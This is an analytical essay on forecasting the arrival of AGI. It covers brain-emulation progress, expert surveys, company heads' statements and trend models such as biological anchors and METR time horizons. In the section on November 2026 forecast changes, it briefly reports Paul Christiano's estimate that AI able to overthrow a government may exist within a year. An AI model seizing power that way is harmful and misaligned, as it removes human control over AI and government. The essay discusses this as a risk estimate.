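In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces of brain. The largest, published in 2025 by the MICrONS consortium, is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a fly's brain, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as a fly's. The consortium also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the living mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what the cells did with how they connect. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of about 1,700 neurons, or 1.4% of those in the piece.

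Simulations have meanwhile reached the human brain's neuron count, because a program can have as many neurons as the computer has room for. A Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. In 2023 Wenlian Lu and colleagues in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. Their simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

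Because Lu and colleagues had no map of individual connections, they used brain scans to estimate how likely neurons in one part of the brain were to connect to those in another. The scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each containing about 2 million neurons on average. Their program then drew the individual connections at random using these estimates. The resulting model has the right number of neurons, but its connections are not those of any real person. They adjusted it until its activity resembled scans of people looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 in the cortex. But scans average over huge numbers of cells, so very different networks could match them equally well.

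### Scoring the Human Brain Project

The best-known forecast in brain simulation came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. In 2009 he told a TED audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Blue Brain planned to complete a cell-by-cell simulation of a rat's brain by 2014 and of a human brain by 2023. In 2013 the European Union adopted the goal in the Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

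Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 that criticised the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. The project then focused more on brain atlases, software and shared computing. It ended in September 2023 without having emulated a human brain.

Blue Brain's largest recent model, published in 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A rat has about 200 million neurons, so ten years after the deadline for a whole rat brain, the project had modelled about 2% of one. A human brain has 20,000 times as many neurons as the model.

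Even Blue Brain's model didn't copy a particular rat's brain. The project placed model neurons in a virtual piece of cortex, connected those whose branches came close enough, and removed connections until their density looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised this method for producing a brain that was realistically connected only in a statistical sense. Many combinations of settings can also produce the same activity, so it is hard to tell whether such a model works for the right reasons.

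Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons in 2023, so Markram's forecast for that year came true by neuron count alone. But he had promised detailed models of real cells, and by that standard he was very far off. The computers he needed largely became available, but he also needed measurements of the cells and their wiring, which would still have been missing however well Europe managed the project.

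### The size of the job

A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published images of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it the same way would produce

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 = about 1.7 zettabytes,

or 1.7 billion terabytes. The table compares the job for a mouse and a person. The imaging and storage estimates come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The other two rows apply FlyWire's proofreading time per neuron and their estimate of the full cost of mapping a neuron in a recent zebrafish project, about $100.

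| Requirement | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Storage, at a resolution of 10 nanometres | 1 exabyte | 2,000–2,800 exabytes |
| Imaging | 20 microscopes for 4 years | 30,000 microscopes for 10 years |
| Proofreading | 17,000 person-years | 20 million person-years |
| Total cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Storage is the easiest of these problems. Compression can already shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes. Imaging is much harder to pay for. Running an advanced microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so 30,000 of them would cost at least $2.6 trillion over ten years.

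Proofreading looks worse still. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, and at that rate the whole brain would take about 150 million person-years. Software must follow a fibre one millimetre long through about 50,000 images. To do this without a mistake 90% of the time, it can make only about one error per 475,000 images. Some human fibres are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

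Better software is quickly reducing the work of proofreading. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest methods make at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, so proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammal brain should now cost about as much as imaging it. Another method marks each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so a program can recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap or a damaged slice.

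The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for a fish, a factor of 165 in roughly 40 years. Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require another 860-fold fall, which would take about 50 years at the same average pace. This estimate is rough because it uses only two data points and ignores the larger size of human neurons. AI could also make the cost fall much faster.

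### Which step holds emulation back

Either imaging or proofreading would stop the work on a human brain today, but money, more machines and better software could solve both problems. Working out how the cells behave could remain a problem even then, as it has for the worm. An electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but little about the proteins that determine how it responds. Researchers can label about 20 proteins with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary microscopes can see finer detail, but nobody knows which proteins an emulation needs.

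Researchers can't fill the gap by recording every neuron either. Light scatters in brain tissue, so the best methods in mice record at most about a million neurons near the surface, roughly 1% of the brain. In people, surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at a time from a single probe. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible.

Scientists would therefore have to learn in small animals how a cell's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply those rules to human cells. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls this step functionalization and treats it as a separate problem from scanning. It already looked like a serious problem in 2008, when the roadmap described in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* called for only modest gains in microscope resolution but a research push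 to infer what neurons and synapses do.

A zebrafish larva may soon provide a good test of simulating a brain from its wiring. Researchers recorded the activity of more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours, and are now mapping the same fish's wiring. If a model based on the wiring predicts the recorded activity much better than programs trained on the recordings alone, researchers can infer a good part of what microscopes can't record from the brain's structure. If it doesn't, cheaper scanning won't bring us much closer to emulating a human brain.

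### What this means for the date of AGI

People who work on emulation don't expect a human one soon. A summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) ran a model many times with different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is feasible at all. The Human Brain Project gives some reason to think even these dates are too early, since people in the field tend to be optimistic about it.

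The first human emulation might not meet the definitions behind most AGI forecasts either. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* counts an emulated person as AGI, and such a person would meet Legg's definition of "minimal AGI" by being able to do what people typically do. But a single emulated accountant couldn't outperform professionals in every occupation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires. Developers would have to emulate many experts or speed up the accountant's learning enormously. They would also have to make the emulation affordable. Running on 14,000 chips at the speed of Lu and colleagues' simulation, it would take at least 65 years to do a year's work.

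AI could speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons, checking the results and finding rules that link a cell's structure to its behaviour. This makes emulation more likely, but not much more likely to arrive before AGI, because AI that is better at neuroscience is probably also closer to AGI. A forecaster shouldn't treat the two routes as independent, since if emulation arrives early, AI will probably have advanced very fast too.

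Brain research could have a larger effect by giving AI developers ideas long before anyone emulates a person. Studies of the visual cortex in the 1960s, done without a connectome, helped inspire the networks that later learned to recognise images. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) notes that modern AI is built very differently from a brain, and suggests that brain models could reveal how evolution solved hard computing problems. Learning continually and learning from few examples are obvious candidates. However, a connectome shows a brain's connections at one moment, and these abilities depend on how the connections change. Recordings of synapses during learning would probably help more than a larger map, but researchers still can't track such changes reliably.

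Emulation matters most to forecasters who doubt that present AI methods will lead to AGI. Suppose one of them gives those methods a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2065, and gives emulation a 20% chance of succeeding by then if those methods fail. Counting emulation raises her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2065 from 60% to 68%. It hardly changes her estimate for 2035, because emulating a human brain would require very large advances in imaging, proofreading and cell biology within nine years.

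## Judging forecasts given by people

Most published dates for AGI are people's opinions, given in surveys, on forecasting sites or in interviews. People can consider things that trend lines don't cover, such as how close researchers seem to be to an AI that learns on the job. But their answers also depend on who they are, what they had seen when they answered, and the wording of the question.

### Who answers AI Impacts' surveys

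AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times, in almost the same words. Portfolio gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of HLMI at 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came 27 years closer over eight years. The date changed most between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. In 2023, AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from new respondents.

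For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 answers, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate biases a result only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, describes several precautions, including paying respondents about $50 and sending an invitation that mentions the future of AI progress but not its risks. Grace also looked up details of people who didn't answer in 2023. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier. A balanced sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

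The shortage of people from leading AI companies probably matters more. Their researchers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses, so fewer of them are invited. They know the newest models best, but they also have a financial interest in optimism. Including more of them would probably have made the forecast date earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

The answers also date from December 2024, before GPT-5. In the 14 months before the survey, the median moved five years closer. At that pace, it would have moved another eight years by November 2026, from 2042 to 2034. But researchers who could see such a change coming should already have allowed for it, and Metaculus users moved their date later during part of the same period. Taking a few years off 2042 is reasonable, but taking off all eight relies on a very short trend.

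### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts randomly asks some respondents for years and others for probabilities. Adamczewski reports the median answers about HLMI in 2023, before any curve-fitting.

| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

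People who had to name a year put the 50% point in 2043, while people who had to name a probability put it in 2063. Respondents got one question or the other at random, so the question itself must have caused most of this 20-year difference. The same thing happened with full automation of labour, where the 10% point was 40 years away for respondents who named a year and 50 years away for those who named a probability. Nobody has established why, but perhaps people give low percentages when they are unsure, and fairly near years when they have to name one.

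AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer, the combined result hardly changed.

How one combines the curves makes much more difference. Suppose three people give HLMI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%. If they give 20%, 95% and 99% by 2080, the average is about 71% and the median is 95%. Compared with an average, a median therefore makes arrival by an early date look less likely and arrival by a late date more likely. AI Impacts uses the average. Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence. He also combines the questions about tasks and occupations, which he regards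 as two wordings of the same question.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The average forecast for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a large minority of respondents gave it almost no chance of happening for centuries. The 2110 in the same row comes from Adamczewski's recalculation and differs slightly from the 2116 that AI Impacts published.

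A single date also hides how much the researchers disagree. In the combined forecast, the middle half of respondents gave anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. Writers usually quote the earlier of the two main dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski found that six of the seven articles he located citing a date from the 2023 survey gave only that one.

### Panels, forecasting sites and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel it selects of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. It asks superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, the same questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100.

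The Forecasting Research Institute surveys many of the same people each time, so it can tell a change of opinion from a change of respondents. In 2025 and again in 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale of technologies where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. It reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of these people changed their answer by no more than one point in nine months. This suggests that the panel changes its mind slowly, though it answered before METR published its study of Anthropic.

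Because the AGI date depends on the panel's agreement, someone who expects AGI in 2040 could reasonably answer 2045 if she thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept that it has arrived. The Institute has itself confused such a question with an ordinary forecast. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI, but the Institute presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its report after critics objected in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

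*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and half from each person's own uncertainty. If the same is true of AGI dates, the panel's combined forecast should have a spread about 1.4 times as wide as a typical panellist's. The disagreement can be very large. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, to which a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30% or less.

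Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the people who do tend to be unusually interested in AI. In 2020 their median date for general AI was about 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, they gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than a year before. In late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032, so it had barely moved since February. For weakly general AI, an easier target, the list showed August 2028.

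Other forecasters using the Metaculus definition of general AI have given very different dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, a group of successful forecasters called Samotsvety gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but Samotsvety's members had also studied AI more closely and were more inclined to think it important, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

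*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from the early 2010s that avoids this problem because several groups answered the same question at about the same time. The median answer was 2040 among people from conferences on AGI and 2050 among some of the most-cited AI researchers, so the choice of group changed the date by ten years.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked its 103 researchers to choose a period instead of giving a probability. According to Playtech, 22.3% thought AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years. Together they make up just under half, so the median respondent chose the next period, three to five years. These answers are recent, but some respondents seem to have interpreted the terms generously. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a quarter also said that AI can already speed up its own development with minimal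 human help, which goes well beyond what METR found at Anthropic.

### Heads of AI companies

Heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal results months before outsiders do. This helps them predict the coming year, but it helps much less with the 2030s, which depend on research nobody has done yet. They also have an interest in persuading investors that AGI is close.

Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents. The middle of his range moved about four years closer in ten months, which suggests either that he saw very strong new evidence or that he held his earlier dates loosely. He has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public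 take AI more seriously, so his dates are a better guide to his forecast than his tone.

Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast since 2011, when he told an interviewer there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He gave the same date to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. Because he reached it long before today's models existed, he can't have chosen it to suit this year's investors, but it also doesn't show how much evidence he thinks those models' results add.

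Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but could take much longer. "As early as" gives the near end of a range, not a median, though people often quote the 2026 date as his prediction.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 days, it should arrive by March 2030, and if it means 5,000, by the middle of 2038. Such a forecast is very hard to score. Anyone can later check the forecasts in Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*. One has a stated definition and dated probabilities. Another gives a 50% chance that, once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will take less than ten years to do half of them in practice.

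Commercial interest can also favour late dates. LeCun's company works on alternatives to language models, so he gains if investors believe that language models won't lead to AGI. Knowing a forecaster's interest helps us guess the direction of an error, but not its size. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that company heads were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expected in six months took between 6 and 18 months.

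### Who changed their minds in November 2026

After METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, several well-known commentators forecast earlier dates or issued much more urgent warnings. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel also revised his views.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Such AI would be far beyond AGI, so on the same condition his chance of AGI by late 2027 must be at least one in three. His main reason,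 in the lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself, and the slowdown he wants would hardly help OpenAI's revenue. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, whose work on keeping AI under control becomes more important if he is right.

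Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively", she meant that this follows from extending a trend, not that it was her own median forecast. She also asked for much more and better evidence.

These warnings are far from independent. Lifland and his colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and METR began as a team inside his Alignment Research Center. These ties don't make the warnings wrong, but if METR has misread Anthropic's data, the warnings will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

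A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With five people and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 forecasters. Large surveys suffer from the same problem. If the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' survey had errors with a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because they read the same papers and news, they would be worth about ten independent forecasters. Both correlations are illustrative, since nobody can measure them before AGI arrives.

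Others were less impressed by METR's report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who said the report "is missing too much". The magazine notes that OpenAI's data had strengthened the case for slower progress. These critics also doubt that spending will keep rising as it has.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gives more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that both men regard this as a fairly small difference. The difference looks much larger in their headline dates, but those dates are for different events. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

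Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November changes but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace of progress. METR's report contained little news for anyone who had believed the companies, but people who had dismissed their statements as marketing had a better reason to revise their forecasts once outsiders had seen the data.

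### Discounting two forecasts

Before comparing forecasts from different people, a reader should check that they concern the same event and then ask five questions:

1. How old are the answers, and what has happened since? The publication date can be almost two years later than the answers.
2. Who could answer, and who actually did? If a group consists of people drawn to AI, expect its date to be too early. If it leaves out people who have used the newest models, expect its date to be too late.
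3. What does the forecaster gain if others believe the date? This matters most when the forecast is too vague to be proved wrong.
4. Does the forecaster know AI, forecasting or both? Researchers may know one kind of algorithm very well without being good at judging the whole field. Superforecasters earned their records on short-term political and economic questions, which are very different from AGI. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the two kinds of expertise led to medians only three years apart.
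5. Which evidence does the forecast share with others? Several people who cite METR's report should count as only slightly more than one.

The table applies these questions to AI Impacts' latest date and to Hassabis's, as they stood in November 2026.

| | AI Impacts: 2042 | Hassabis: 2028 or 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities |
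| Age | 23 months | About one month |
| Who answered | 1,580 published researchers, with too few from leading companies | One company head |
| Interest | Little for most respondents | Google sells AI, and he wants governments to prepare |
| Expertise | AI research, but usually not forecasting | AI research, with a view of unreleased models |
| Shared evidence | Public research and news up to 2024 | Google's internal results as well as public ones |
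| Likely error | Too late | Too early |

Subtracting two to eight years from AI Impacts' date, to adjust for the survey's age and missing respondents, gives 2034 to 2040. Todd's rule of thumb multiplies Hassabis's predicted wait of two to three years by one to three, giving two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. The rule comes from much shorter predictions, so the later end of that range is especially uncertain.

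The middle of the range is now 2037 for AI Impacts and about 2032 for Hassabis. The gap has shrunk from 13 or 14 years to about five, and the physical work in AI Impacts' definition could easily explain that. But the forecasts are this close only if we use the researchers' answers about tasks. In the same survey, the researchers gave 2098 as the date for automating every occupation, and no reasonable discount for age or selection brings that close to Hassabis's date.

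## Judging forecasts computed from trends

A forecaster can calculate a date for AGI instead of asking people for one. She takes a quantity that has been growing steadily, picks the level she thinks would amount to AGI, and works out when the quantity will reach it. The date depends on the measured trend, the threshold, and a rule for whether the trend will continue, speed up or level off. Anyone can change one of the three and see how far the date moves, which nobody can do with a survey answer. But the threshold and the rule are largely matters of opinion. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its influential models against, and that nobody has independently validated those models.

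### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. She projected how much training compute a developer could afford, to estimate when it would be enough to train a transformative AI. People call the model "biological anchors" because she based that threshold on biology.

Cotra first estimated how much computation a general AI system would do while running. She started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and allowed about ten times as much, in case engineers use computation less efficiently than evolution does. She then estimated the computation needed for training in six ways. The lowest estimate, about 10^24 FLOP, started from the computation a brain does while a child grows up. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, was the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history. Most of the others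 extrapolated from the known relation between a neural network's size and the amount of training it needs. She weighted the six estimates and projected spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to calculate the probability, for each year, that someone could afford a large enough training run.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the Bio Anchors model's original median forecast as 2053. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. A year later, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and the model's median moved to 2043.

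Critics mostly attacked the biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one's needs from the other's. So far, though, the model's assumption about algorithms has done worse than the biology. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, relying mainly on one study of how much less computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Algorithms actually improved by about 200% a year. The projections of spending and chip prices were close. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biological anchors also fit quite well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, though that is a subjective judgement.

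In a rough calculation, changing only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the median forecast from 2053 to 2037. Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation and developers spend 1.41 times as many dollars, which is close to Cotra's long-run assumptions. Effective computation then grows by a factor of 2.4 a year if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and by a factor of 5.6 if they improve by 200%. The second rate is almost twice the first on a logarithmic scale, so a wait of 33 years from 2020 falls to 17.

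### Extending METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon allows a simpler calculation, with no need to estimate what a brain does. If the horizon is now *h*, the threshold is *H*, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours in spring 2026. A threshold of 2,000 hours, about one person's work in a year, is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019, and several later estimates were close to four months. The table applies all three rates to the 16-hour starting point and to two others.

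| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 89 days | At four months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success, METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 7 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes, 80% success, METR's tasks, spring 2026 | 9.3 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's own research, October 2026 | 13 | End of 2029 | Early 2031 | Autumn 2033 |

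With the first starting point, going from the fastest rate to the slowest adds about two years. At four months a doubling, going from the first starting point to the last adds about two and a half years. Whether the forecaster starts from METR's tasks or from Naam's estimate for real work therefore matters just as much as the rate, though people argue mostly about the rate. Naam would object to using the four-month rate in the last row, because he finds slower growth at OpenAI.

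The choice of threshold has a similar effect. If AGI requires a horizon of ten years' work instead of one, every date computed with the four-month doubling time moves 13 months later. If a month's work is enough, the dates move about 14 months earlier. Nobody has evidence for any of these values. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of the total shift in his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The rest came mainly from newer models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time.

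By August, the group was calling this a huge weakness of the method. It is unclear what horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### How the trend bends

A steady doubling time is itself an assumption about the future. The AI 2027 model of April 2025 also allowed for a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes a fraction *s* less, then *n* doublings take

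*D* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*) / *s*

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (*s* = 10%), the seven doublings from 16 hours take 21 months, and the 13 doublings from 16 minutes take 30. With a constant doubling time, they would take 28 and 51 months. When *s* is 10%, an infinite number of doublings takes 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

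A critic who writes as titotal considered this the model's worst flaw. Once the curve has such a date built in, AI's present abilities hardly affect the forecast. For example, if the horizon were 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, the curve would still reach 2,000 hours within three years, only 14 months later. With a steady doubling time, the same change would delay that by almost four years. titotal also argued that the choice of curve had been given little justification, and that the curve fitted METR's earlier results badly when extended backwards.

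Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged some of the mistakes titotal found and paid a $500 bounty for them, but they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argue that the curve accelerates because a person who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones may require many. People can also work on a problem for as long as they live, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no fixed horizon, and a steady exponential trend could never describe it. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right figure.

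titotal's criticism did have an effect. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of the points were useful in building the model's replacement.

To help choose between curves, a forecaster can fit each one to part of the past data and check how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability. Three of them, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's horizon, clearly accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. But the best predictor for those three was two straight lines with a break between them, and the break seems to reflect the arrival of reasoning models. A better training method can change the slope once without changing it again, so this result favours a steady trend at the newer, faster rate over a curve that keeps steepening.

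The same data can't rule out a curve that levels off. An S-shaped curve looks exponential until it nears its turning point, and earlier data reveal very little about where that point is. METR's original paper put it far in the future. A forecaster who expects growth to slow therefore needs a reason from outside the data, and the most concrete one is a shortage of chips or money. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, such a shortage delays the longest horizons by years but would hardly affect a forecast for 2027.

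### The stages of the AI Futures model

The horizon calculation gives a single date and doesn't explain why progress should continue until then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an attempt to explain this. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model follows AI from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

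The model starts with a company's programmers and AI agents working together, and the agents take over more of the coding as effective compute grows. Eventually the company reaches the automated coder milestone, when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People still decide which experiments to run. AI's skill at this, called "research taste", is also assumed to improve with effective compute. When AI has enough research taste as well as coding ability, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It then improves itself until it becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

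The automated coder is an easier target than the one in AI 2027. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a "superhuman coder" as AI that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. The new model still put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

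The hardest number to set is how much effective compute the automated coder needs. It was first set by extrapolating METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on uplift and the other on revenue.

Uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The authors assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that no uplift at all counts as zero. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

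5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The threshold is easier to justify than a horizon, because a company that could do without its programmers must be getting a very large speed-up. Present uplift is much harder to measure. METR's attempt to repeat its trial with developers gave 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

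The doubling time is also based largely on staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. As the AI Futures Project explains, a constant bias in these answers would leave the growth rate roughly right. But the first figure is the median answer from some of the Anthropic staff who use its coding agent most, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from asking different people and summarizing their answers differently.

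Forecasting from revenue requires guessing how much a leading AI company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is public evidence that AI is useful to somebody, and it has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. But it can grow for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises, even if neither company's growth does. If OpenAI starts with 80% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic has the rest and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

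The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date. He took this as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because he chose the numbers for all three. The group admits that its members' existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. His two colleagues used the same model and got very different dates for the automated coder, partly because they chose other numbers and partly because they adjusted the results by hand.

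| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
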